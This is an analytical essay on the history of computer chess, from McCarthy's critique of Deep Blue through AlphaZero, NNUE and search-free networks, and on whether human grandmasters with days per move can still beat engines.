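In his June 1997 book review *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy accepted that computers had reached world-champion level at chess but complained about how they had done it. He recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's 1965 remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, a reference to the fruit fly on which geneticists worked out much of their science. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated from 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing. The result would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

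He named three things human players do that programs will need to do to solve problems harder than chess. They consider only promising moves. They reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this too, but the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times each. Human players also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each part somewhat separately. Early programs used the first two methods until programmers replaced them with computing power.

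To illustrate the third, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as normal chess, but programs would be unable to search deeply. If the wide board offered four times as many moves in each position, each extra ply would multiply alpha-beta's work by about 12 instead of 6, and Deep Blue would search eight or nine plies instead of 12. That is a smaller loss than McCarthy suggests, but those plies would have to cover several separate battles at once.

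As a remedy, he proposed a tournament with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines. He was confident that programs could play at champion level with far less computing than Deep Blue used. Fritz's results on a laptop soon supported this, but they do not show that Fritz had the human mechanisms he wanted people to study.

A common reply to such complaints is that people keep redefining intelligence to exclude whatever machines have just learned to do. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". If every success shows only that the task never needed intelligence, the claim that machines lack intelligence becomes untestable.

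This is a good reply to someone who said that only a mind like ours could play championship chess and then, after 1997, called chess mere calculation. It does not work against McCarthy, who had written in the 1980s that chess involves only some of the mechanisms of general intelligence and that chess programming had become a sport. He had also said in advance what would satisfy him, and his criteria can be tested by checking whether a program plays well with little computation or copes with a wider board.

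The computer scientist McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the usual argument that searching millions of positions "blindly" cannot be intelligent, because any real explanation of intelligence must eventually rely on steps that are not themselves intelligent. If grandmasters unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others they have studied, we call it insight only because we cannot watch them do it. A computer doing the same would look as mechanical as Deep Blue. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent. His defence is sound, but it answers only one argument against the machine's intelligence and gives no reason to think that its methods would work on anything else.

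Whether chess is AI-complete depends on how far the methods that win at chess carry over to other problems. Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, thought the skills used to create it could also conquer other games, most likely shogi (Japanese chess), but that Go "might still be well beyond a computer's reach in the near future". If he did not expect these methods to produce even a strong Go program soon, they were far from enough for general intelligence. Deep Blue and its successors are therefore counterexamples to the claim that every feasible way to reach championship chess at tournament speed is also a way to reach general intelligence.

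### Breakthroughs and ideas

Even if programmers needed no breakthrough, they did need ideas. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move, and Hsu estimates that alpha-beta made its search up to 40 billion times faster. No plausible improvement in hardware could have replaced that. Quiescence search also helped greatly. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program that used it played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search multiplied the number of positions by two to four, while four more plies could multiply it by a thousand.

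The team also had new ideas. Programs check whether a position has occurred before by looking it up in a table, because comparing it with each of the last 32 positions would be wastefully slow in software. Hsu realised that circuits could make all the comparisons fast enough, and could then also detect when a position was about to repeat. He also used a filter like those in audio equipment to predict the slow part of the evaluation from its recent values, because neighbouring positions tend to have similar scores. These ideas were clever, but each made an existing method faster or more accurate.

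In 1997, McDermott described progress in computer chess as the result of many small improvements. A year earlier, he had told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player*, a blog post on the Adams match from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, goes further and argues that better algorithms had contributed much more than faster hardware. It gives no measurements, and Deep Blue, with its 480 chips, fits this claim poorly. But the post also says most of the effort went into deciding when to stop calculating and when to calculate more deeply, which is consistent with the 40-ply extensions.

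Whether Chow was right that machines needed no significant new ideas depends on the starting date. They still needed at least alpha-beta after Shannon's 1950 paper, but after Chess 4.5 in the 1970s they needed no concept that Deep Blue's builders regarded as fundamentally new.

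## Neural-network engines and the sources of progress since 1997

Princeton CITP gave no measurements for its 2005 claim about algorithms and hardware, but researchers and programmers have since tried to measure how much each contributed. Their estimates of software's share of the progress range from a tenth to three quarters, mostly because they compared different things.

### Dividing the gains between hardware and software

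The lowest estimate of software's contribution comes from the record of leading programs from 1957 to 2019 in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Their ratings rose by 37.6 points per year, and the computing power behind them grew by 38 per cent per year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. If computing power caused that entire gain, growth of 38 per cent adds 34 points per year and leaves fewer than 4 for software. But programmers were also improving their software during those decades, and a comparison that includes only computing power attributes to it the effects of anything else that improved at the same time.

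Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated the gain from faster hardware and credited the rest to software. She found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points per year over four decades, and that hardware could account for roughly half. The hardware estimate is the weak point. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating list to machines with twice the speed, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. After Grace subtracted her estimates for the cores and the operating system, between 0 and 30 points remained for the doubled speed, compared with 60 in programmers' folklore. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace considered her estimates of software progress optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the problems on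 which progress is fast.

A more direct method is to run old and new programs on the same machine. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports that Robert Hyatt did this with his engine Crafty and found the newer version 360 points stronger than the one from fifteen years earlier. Hyatt had also found that doubling the speed added about 80 points, so the post attributes 800 points to a thousandfold speedup and about a third of the total gain to software. The thousandfold figure and the choice of Crafty both favour hardware. If speed doubles every two years, it increases by a factor of 180 in fifteen years, not 1,000. Crafty had also fallen well behind the best engines by then, so its progress understates what software could do.

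In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) matched Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, against a recent version of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was too wide to measure. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one, while affordable processors had become about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed about five doublings of effective computing power and hardware about three.

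Hippke put software's share at 50 to 70 per cent. The eightfold speedup gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points, and Hippke counted these as hardware's part of the gap between the two versions. They equal half of the 379-point gap on one rating list and 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's tests against itself. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they already measure software alone. The 189 points should be added to each gap, not subtracted from it, which raises software's share to between two thirds and just over three quarters. The experiment's main weakness is that Hippke tried only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

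*The future of computer chess* (Zhukov and syzygy, 2025) discusses a more lopsided test. Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, reportedly had 1,000 times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network, on the same kind of computer, and still lost heavily. In the same discussion, the programmer Chris Whittington objected that many newer techniques work only with large amounts of memory, so part of this software progress is really hardware progress. Another participant gave the example of ice4, an engine that fits into 4,096 bytes and has a rating of 3151 on one engine list. This suggests that the objection has limits, although a program's size is not the same as the memory it uses while it runs.

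Kominek (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, measured how much five versions of Stockfish gain from examining twice as many positions per move. The table gives the largest gain he found for each version.

| Version | Released | Largest gain from one doubling | Score against itself at half the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.3.1 | 2009 | 100 | 64% |
| Stockfish 2.1.1 | 2011 | 119 | 67% |
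| Stockfish 5 | 2014 | 150 | 70% |
| Stockfish 11 | 2020 | 229 | 79% |
| Stockfish 16 | 2023 | 319 | 86% |

Kominek concluded that software had contributed much more than speed. He acknowledged that comparing engines at a fixed number of positions does not measure how well they manage their time, and that the work per position had changed by a factor of about two. Stockfish 16's largest gain also occurs at far fewer positions than engines search in normal play.

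His table helps explain why the studies disagree. Let R(s, h) be the rating of software s on hardware h. If we replace the program first, software's contribution is R(new, old) − R(old, old). If we replace the machine first, it is R(new, new) − R(old, new). These results agree only if faster hardware helps both programs equally, which it did not in Kominek's tests. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes two matches. One would find how little computing a new engine needs to beat an old one on the old machine. The other would find how much computing an old engine needs to compete on the new machine. The matches answer different questions, so no single percentage can replace both results.

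Developing chess engines also takes computing power. In a later exchange in the same forum, Blass, Czub and Kominek (2025) discuss how new hardware makes new kinds of program possible. Kominek points out that Stockfish's developers use what amounts to a supercomputer to improve a program for laptops and phones. He calls the relationship between hardware and software a causal loop that nobody can fully untangle. The exact split between the two matters less for Chow's claim than what the software improvements were.

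### Hundreds of small improvements

Regan credits two techniques with much of the software gain. One is the null move, which Deep Blue's contemporaries already used. The other is late move reductions, which spread among leading engines in the 2000s. With late move reductions, an engine searches the first few moves on its list to full depth and the rest less deeply, because engines order their moves well and those near the end are rarely best. If a later move scores well, the engine searches it again to full depth.

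The saving compounds because it recurs at every level of the tree. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 6, a 12-ply search takes about 2.2 billion units of work. If each ply only doubles the work, the same effort reaches 31 plies. The engine may now not find a quiet winning move until a later round of the search. But Regan cites an experiment in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat one ten years older running on hardware fifty times as fast, so the risk was evidently worth taking. The early selective programs took a greater risk, because an engine that reduces a move can still search it more deeply later.

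Programmers also stopped setting the weights in their evaluation functions by hand. In one common method, a computer takes millions of positions from finished games and uses the S-shaped curve from the Elo formula to convert the engine's score for each into an expected result. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the expected and actual results. Hsu had wanted something similar for Deep Thought.

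Tuning probably also contributed to the largest jump in engine ratings before neural networks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the Swedish ratings rose in a nearly straight line, except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress. The list introduced new hardware at the same time as the engine Rybka 3, but Grace also found jumps on two other lists whose hardware had not changed. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, attributes much of Rybka 3's improvement to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tuned its evaluation by testing changes in games. The size of the jump is uncertain, because an organiser of one of these two lists told Grace that changes in its rating method had probably caused some of its later jumps.

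Stockfish's developers do this kind of testing with a system called Fishtest, which has run on volunteers' computers since 2013. Anyone can propose a change. The system plays the changed version against the current one until a statistical test accepts or rejects the change, first in games with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, then in games six times as long. *Useful data*, a page of the project's measurements, shows how small a successful change can be. A change has an even chance of passing the first test if it helps the engine as much as a 0.24 per cent increase in speed would, which is about half a rating point. For the second test, the figures are 0.70 per cent and one point.

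No programmer could notice a gain of one Elo point by watching games. If 60 per cent of games are draws, it takes about 190,000 games to reduce the standard error to half a point, which is small enough to distinguish a one-point gain from chance. Developers need many candidate changes and enough computers to test them, but they rarely need to explain why a change works.

Designers improved their engines by testing one modification after another within alpha-beta search, so progress did not have to wait for one decisive concept. Several hundred refinements could still add up to a new kind of program. Supporting this view, the programmer who had taken over the engine Komodo wrote in a 2015 comment under Regan's post that the previous ten years had made the inside of engines unrecognisable, with programs about ten times as complex and far more selective.

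### AlphaZero

The large conceptual change came in December 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which grew out of its Go programs. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without human games or an evaluation function written by programmers. It used a deep neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute an output from a chess position. The output is a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 and 1, which predicts the result of the game.

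AlphaZero's search does not go through the tree ply by ply. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows one line until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. At each position s along the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the earlier simulations that went through the move, and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move. C sets the weight of exploration and grows slowly with N(s). When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the line. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

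Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and C is 1.25. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 3 visits and an average of 0.05. The formula gives about 0.20 for A and 0.36 for B, so the next simulation tries B although its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.05, B gets five more visits before A is ahead again. If one of those visits finds a strong continuation, B's average rises and the search visits it more often.

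Unlike the early selective programs, AlphaZero can still find a good move that its network initially underrates. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing as the search visits its alternatives, so the network's mistake delays the move's discovery but does not rule it out.

Training repeats a simple loop. The network starts with random numbers, and AlphaZero plays games against itself with 800 simulations per move. For each position it records the share of visits each move received, π, and the final result of the game, z. The program then adjusts the network so that its probabilities p move closer to π and its value v moves closer to z, by reducing

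(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. The sum runs over the legal moves. The loop works because a search that looks ahead chooses better moves than the network does at first glance. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, which makes the next search better still.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate 44 million games of chess in nine hours, and 64 newer ones to train AlphaZero's network. By DeepMind's own measurements, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours.

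### The two matches against Stockfish

In the first match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, or a lead of 100 rating points. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, criticised the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to save time for critical positions. It ran on 64 processor threads, many more than its developers had properly tested, with a transposition table of one gigabyte, far too small for that many threads. It had no opening book or endgame tablebases, and the version was a year old.

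DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a longer paper in *Science* in December 2018. In a match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table and endgame tablebases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57 per cent corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points, about half its lead in the first match, though that match had so few games that some of the difference may be chance. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and, in a separate test, won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

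The complaint that AlphaZero and Stockfish had unequal hardware cannot be settled neutrally, because AlphaZero ran on four specialised neural-network processors that Stockfish could not have used. The number of positions each program examined is a better guide to how differently they worked. In 2018 AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero was a thousand times as selective, though it still examined far more positions than any human.

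Volunteers soon rebuilt the method as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero (Leela). It beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship in 2019 and again in 2020, so the evidence for the method's success does not depend on DeepMind's own tests.

### A small network inside the old search

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted half of the new idea, replacing most of the engine's evaluation function with a neural network but keeping its alpha-beta search. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had designed this type of network for shogi engines in 2018, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish. It is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed, and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

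The network is fast because most moves change only a few of its inputs. In the first version, each input stands for one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square, which makes about 41,000 inputs per side. At most 30 are active at a time, one for each piece other than the kings. Each active input contributes a list of 256 numbers, and the network adds up these lists for each side. An ordinary move changes only one piece's square, so the engine subtracts one list and adds another, which takes 512 operations per side instead of up to 7,680. When a king moves, the engine has to recalculate the sum for that side. Three small layers then turn the two sums into a score.

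The first network learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's search had produced with the old, hand-written evaluation. It could therefore estimate, without searching ahead, what the old program had needed a search of several plies to find. Later networks also learned from Leela's games. In early 2024 Stockfish released a version without any hand-written evaluation function.

In Stockfish's tests, the first network added roughly 80 to 100 points, although the engine examined fewer positions per second. The jump is clearly visible in the data of *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which treats a gain of ΔE points as equivalent to multiplying speed by e^(ΔE/143). By that formula, a gain of 90 points is equivalent to running 1.9 times as fast, or nearly one doubling. By Regan's 2014 estimate of about 30 points per doubling, it would equal three doublings, or six years of hardware progress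 at the traditional rate of one doubling every two years. NNUE was by far the largest single improvement in Stockfish's recent history, but the first network's gain was only about a seventh of the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, also measured in self-play.

### Strong play without search

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind dropped search entirely in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in their positions, which gave about 15 billion examples. They used these to train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. The network estimates the winning chances after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the best estimate without examining the opponent's possible replies.

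The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Lichess ratings are generally higher than official ones, and fast games leave people little time to calculate, so the rating does not mean the network equals a grandmaster at tournament speed. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is because people resign lost positions that programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game. They let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its best moves as almost certain to win. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat an earlier one.

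This program evaluates around 35 positions per move, about as many as the master in Shannon's example considers. No other strong program has come as close to the pattern recognition that psychologists found in human masters. Yet the network's knowledge came from an engine's search, because it learned to approximate results that Stockfish had calculated in advance for billions of moves.

### Twenty years late

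AlphaZero appeared more than twenty years after Kasparov's defeat in New York and eleven years after Kramnik's loss to Deep Fritz. Engines with hand-written evaluation functions were already far stronger than any human by then. In December 2014 Regan rated one of them, Komodo 8, at about 3300, almost 450 points above any human player. So machines did not need neural networks to beat the champion at tournament speed.

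Probably no one could have used AlphaZero's method in 1997. DeepMind's 5,000 processors could perform roughly 4.6 × 10^17 simple operations per second. Based on Hsu's comparison of one chess chip with a general-purpose computer, Deep Blue's 480 chips did the work of about 5 × 10^13 instructions per second. The operations differ in kind, but a roughly 10,000-fold gap is too large for that difference to explain.

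The novelty of the idea is also debatable. Programmers had tried neural networks and related methods for decades before Leela, although Thorsten Czub, in his exchange with Blass and Kominek, says that nobody had considered neural networks in computer chess. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon from self-play in the early 1990s and came close to the best human players. In 1998 the designers of KnightCap reported that their chess program had adjusted its own evaluation function while playing online, and that its rating had risen from 1650 to 2150 in three days. These earlier chess programs lacked a network strong enough to beat hand-written evaluation and the computing power to train one.

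AlphaZero doesn't support the view that a breakthrough was necessary, whether or not its central idea was new in 2017. A new idea would have come too late to explain the defeat of the champions, and if the idea was old, programmers mainly needed better machines to make it work. The dates are less decisive for Chow's higher standard, which includes correspondence play.

### The present gap

Stockfish has won most of the major engine championships since 2020, with Leela usually its closest rival. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Laight and Brunetti (2024) put Stockfish's rating at around 3640 in December 2024. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 17.1, from 2025, gained up to 20 rating points on its predecessor and wins nearly twice as many game pairs as it loses. In a game pair, two engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. Testers often choose openings that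 favour one side, because engines of this strength draw most of their games from balanced positions.

Brunetti reminds Laight that a rating measures only relative performance. Adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change the predicted results of games between them, and since 2006 engines have played almost no games against people at tournament speed that could link the list to the human scale. If the two scales were equivalent, Carlsen at his peak could expect about 1.3 per cent of the points against an engine rated 3640, or one draw in 40 games.

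Rating differences on the engine lists may not hold against human players either. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, Raphexon takes a test result as evidence that Stockfish could play at grandmaster level with 100 positions per second. Bob replies that published ratings have always been inflated, because the top programs gain points by beating weaker ones. In the same discussion, Laskos (2020) estimates that a difference between engines can be almost twice as large as the corresponding difference against top grandmasters. The estimate is plausible for the same reason that Belle's matches against itself probably exaggerated the value of search depth.

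Draws also limit how high an engine's rating can go. Regan calculated in 2014 that if a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine, the engine's rating on the human scale cannot exceed 3600, however well it plays. To reach 4000, it could allow only one draw in 500 games.

Handicap matches avoid the problem of scales, because the engine starts at a disadvantage. In January 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the highest-rated players in the world. It gave him a pawn in each of the first two games, the advantage of a rook for a knight in the third, and four free moves in the fourth. Nakamura drew the first three and lost the last.

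In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in a match of rapid games that the engine started without a knight. The score suggests that Komodo played about 280 rating points below him with this handicap, though six games are too few for a precise figure. The result shows that a grandmaster understands enough chess to convert a large advantage against an opponent that calculates far better.

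An ordinary engine is also badly prepared for such a match. It assumes its opponent will reply as well as it would, so once it is a knight down, it may rate a move that simplifies the game about the same as one that sets problems for the opponent. Leela's developers have since trained networks for games in which Leela starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. These networks learn to keep the position complicated against a weaker opponent. The knight-odds version has beaten grandmasters in fast games. With more time, a grandmaster has a better chance to work out which complications are sound and to exchange pieces until the extra knight decides the game.

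## Grandmasters with days for each move

In 2007, Chow accepted that a team of grandmasters playing at postal speed could easily beat any computer. Kramnik had lost to Deep Fritz only a few months earlier, so the claim holds only if days of thinking help people much more than they help an engine.

### What extra time is worth

An engine given three days per move instead of three minutes has 1,440 times as long to search. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 6, it can search about four plies deeper. In recent engines, each extra ply only doubles the work, so the same increase in time adds ten or eleven plies, though each is less valuable.

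A player with three days for a move can try out variations on a board, write them down, look up similar games and check everything again the next morning. With that much time, Kramnik would almost certainly have seen the mate in one he overlooked. Time also helps with plans that take thirty or forty moves, since a player can work out where the pieces belong without calculating every step.

The correspondence player Simon Hradecky nearly missed a winning move in a world championship semi-final, as he describes in *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, an article for the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). He had analysed between three and ten alternatives for each of his coming moves except the fortieth, where he assumed that his knight had to take a rook. He then noticed the gap in his notes and found the winning queen move, which his engines had not considered either.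 His opponent had apparently made the same assumption, because he had been replying in a few hours and now took two to three weeks.

Hradecky also argues that engines cannot use long thinking times well. He calculates that the engine Fritz would need more than 14,000 years to search 12 plies with 30 moves in each position, so it must ignore most moves and will sometimes miss the best one. His calculation leaves out alpha-beta pruning, which with perfect move ordering would cut the 14,000 years to about 20 minutes. His games are better evidence. In one, an opponent who trusted Fritz made a capture that Fritz rated far above the alternatives, and it turned a drawn ending into a lost one. Some other engines found the draw.

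### Nickel against Hydra

The best-known human success at this speed belongs to Arno Nickel, a German publisher of chess books and a grandmaster of correspondence chess, a separate title from grandmaster in ordinary chess. According to a comment on the Chessgames page *Arno Nickel*, his rating in ordinary chess was only 2100 in 2005. A player with that rating could expect to score about 2 per cent of the points against Michael Adams. *Adams outclassed by HYDRA* (van den Herik, Nunn and Levy, 2005) reports that Adams scored half a point out of six in his match against Hydra.

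Nickel began two games against an earlier version of Hydra in September 2004 and had won both by the following May. Each side had 20 days for the game plus two days for every move. A third game began in July 2005 and was still in progress early the next year. The Chessgames page gives the final score as 2½–½, so the third game must have ended in a draw.

In ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), an interview published just before the Adams match, Nickel said that Hydra had played against chess principles and got into unnecessary difficulties, once in the middlegame and once in the endgame. He thought its speed was meaningless in quiet positions, where searching deeper does not correct a wrong idea. This version of Hydra examined about 40 million positions per second, so in two days it could examine nearly 7 trillion, about 190 times as many as the faster version that played Adams could examine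 in three minutes.

His notes to the games show what he meant. In the first, *Nickel - Hydra*, he thought Hydra should have used a pawn to break up White's centre. Instead it made two dubious moves and let a white knight settle in the middle of the board, where Hydra could not drive it away. Its next moves looked logical but created no real threats. In the second game, which he annotated in *Hydra*, the players reached a level ending with a knight against Nickel's bishop. Nickel writes that a human would have brought the king to the centre and put the pawns on squares the bishop could not attack. Hydra moved its knight to the centre and advanced pawns on the other side. It offered a draw on move 39, which Nickel refused for the sake of the spectators. Three moves later it made a losing king move in a position it could still have held.

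Nickel, however, used engines, as correspondence players are allowed to do. In *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess is alive"), he calls the first game a model of what people and engines can do together, and says that neither could have solved its problems satisfactorily alone. His wins are evidence that Hydra's judgement had gaps that a person with ordinary engines could find and exploit, but they do not show that he could have exploited them without those engines.

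### Nickel against six engines

Nickel had already started another match when he took on Hydra. According to the chess blogger mjf (2004), he began simultaneous games on 1 October 2003 against six engines playing under the names of planets. He knew his colour in each game but not which program he was playing. *Neptune (Computer)*, another Chessgames page, includes a user's list of the engines' identities and the results.

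| Alias | Engine | Nickel's colour | Nickel's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | Junior 8 | White | Draw |
| Mars | Hiarcs 9 | Black | Loss |
| Pluto | Chess Tiger 15 | Black | Draw |
| Saturn | Deep Fritz 8 | Black | Loss |
| Neptune | The King 3.23 | White | Draw |
| Jupiter | Shredder 7/8 | White | Win |

The engines led 3½–1½ when only the Jupiter game remained. Nickel won it, so they took the match by 3½ to 2½.

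He had aimed for 4½–1½, and some followers had expected him to win five or all six games. He blamed the result mainly on unsound play. To avoid draws, he had chosen artificial positions, particularly against Saturn and Neptune, because he believed engines would handle them badly, but the engines handled them well. He was also playing about 25 other correspondence games, working full time and commenting publicly on the match during play. None of the games reached a complicated endgame, where most people thought a human had the best chances.

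Six games are too few to show which side was stronger, and neither side played unaided. Hradecky mentions that Nickel had computer help in this match too. Each engine had an operator who concentrated on a single game, and Nickel had wanted the operators to use their own chess skill to get the best out of the programs. He later admitted that the rules had never made clear how much the operators could intervene. Across the two matches, he scored 5 points out of 9 with engine help, against programs that mostly ran on ordinary computers. His results give little support to the idea that a grandmaster team could easily beat any computer in 2004.

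### Human and engine teams

In 2005, players in the first large freestyle tournament, which impressed Kasparov and Friedman, each had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals, and Nickel told ChessBase that Shredder, Fritz and Junior also got into trouble when they played without human advice, even on strong machines. Nickel also failed to reach the quarter-finals, but he drew with Hydra in 102 moves by building a fortress, a defensive position that the attacker cannot break into. So at the time, people could make an engine stronger even with much less than a day per move.

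A contest in 2006 came closer to a team playing at postal speed. Nickel lost a correspondence game to 2,617 members of Chessgames, who chose their moves jointly. According to Chess Life (2011), the American federation's magazine, someone found the team's key move, a pawn advance, by intuition, and the team then checked it thoroughly with computers. A rematch in 2008 and 2009 ended in a draw. Both sides had engines in both games, so the first game shows that human ideas could still decide a game between computer-assisted players.

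By 2014 the partnership looked less impressive, at least in faster games. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes four games in which the grandmaster Naroditsky used the 2008 engine Rybka 3 against Stockfish 5. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Naroditsky and Rybka lost three games and drew one, scoring half a point. The article rates Rybka at about 3050 and Stockfish at 3290, so Rybka on its own could have expected 0.8 points. The result gives no sign that Naroditsky improved Rybka's play, though four games are too few to show that he made it worse.

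More time should prevent mistakes like his. In the first game he blindly followed a poor suggestion from Rybka, and later rejected a good one because he no longer trusted the program. In the second he kept the position even for 55 moves, then grew tired and instantly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly ranked first. The draw came from an opening that Rybka rated poorly. He blocked the position completely, and Stockfish, which still rated its own side as clearly better, moved its pieces back and forth until the game ended under the fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. So even a very strong engine could misjudge a closed position in 2014, but the match was far too fast to test what grandmasters can do with days for each move.

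When Chow wrote in 2016 that humans still had something to add, he was referring to an article by Leonardo Ljubicic, a leading correspondence player. Ljubicic's own results suggest that what the players added rarely decided a game. According to the ICCF's results, he came third in the 29th world championship final, which began in 2015, with two wins in 16 games, and the winner had three.

### The disappearance of decisive games

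Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with two wins and no losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

Edwards gives two examples of how, a few years earlier, a person could outdo engines. In one opening, a published analysis and the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an ending in which the defender could block all progress. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning ending far beyond the engines' search depth. In 2017, against the Russian correspondence champion, he prepared a bishop move that people and engines had dismissed because a shallow search shows White losing a piece. Engines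 confirmed the idea once he had found it.

In the championship final he tried a slower plan, which was to lure a black pawn forward step by step and then attack on the other side of the board. He needed 37 moves to make the pawn advance one square, and the plan required two more squares. He believed he could force the next step, but not before the fifty-move rule allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

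The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) counted these results in the 25th to 32nd world championship finals.

| Final | Games | Decisive games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 30 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 136 | 24 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 136 | 16 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 136 | 20 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 136 | 13 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 136 | 9 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 136 | 15 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 136 | 17 | 87.5% |

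The draw rate seems to fall after the 30th final, partly because one player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd. At most four of the 120 games among the other 16 players in that final were decisive, a draw rate of about 97 per cent.

### The missing test

A correspondence final compares one person with an engine to another person with an engine. We would expect nearly all draws if people add nothing to their engines, but also if they all add about the same amount, or if a small advantage in chess almost never becomes a win. If all 120 games of an event are drawn, we can be 95 per cent confident that the underlying share of decisive games is below 2.5 per cent. Even if the better player won every decisive game, that would be a lead of only about nine rating points. A player might therefore understand the game noticeably better than an opponent and still score almost the same.

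Scoring games more finely is one way to reveal such differences. Nickel has promoted Emanuel Lasker's old suggestion that a player who stalemates the opponent, leaving him without a legal move but not in check, should get three quarters of a point. Some advantages that now lead only to a draw would then earn more than half a point.

A clean test of Friedman's claim would have a team of grandmasters play without engines, under supervision, against an engine that had the same time for each move and no operator to choose among its suggestions. None of the contests described above meets these conditions. One reader of Naroditsky's article wanted to see almost the same match, with a team of elite grandmasters playing the top computer at perhaps a week per move. If "easily" means winning three quarters of the points, twenty games would probably be enough to test the claim. The hardest condition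 to meet would be supervision, because several grandmasters would have to be kept away from engines for months. The team would also use opening knowledge that engines had helped to produce.

There is some indirect evidence that days of thinking do not remove human error from unaided play. Edwards recently used neural-network engines to analyse his old correspondence games and found that almost all contained serious errors, even though he was strong enough to win a North American invitational event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. Hradecky agrees that blunders decided many games before engines were common. Several grandmasters checking each other would make fewer mistakes than one person playing many games at once, but they would have to make almost none.

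Friedman's claim is also easier to judge than the question of whether people add anything, because it says that the team would *beat* the computer. If the grandmasters cannot win because draws are too easy to hold, the claim is still false. Access to an engine should not make a careful player weaker, since the player can always ignore it. So if human insight alone were enough to beat engines easily, finalists who had both should regularly defeat opponents who relied too much on their machines, but they almost never defeat anyone. Friedman's claim was plausible though unproven in 2004 and is now very probably false. The finalists' results do not prove this, because they play as individuals and few have the over-the-board strength of the grandmasters Friedman had in mind.

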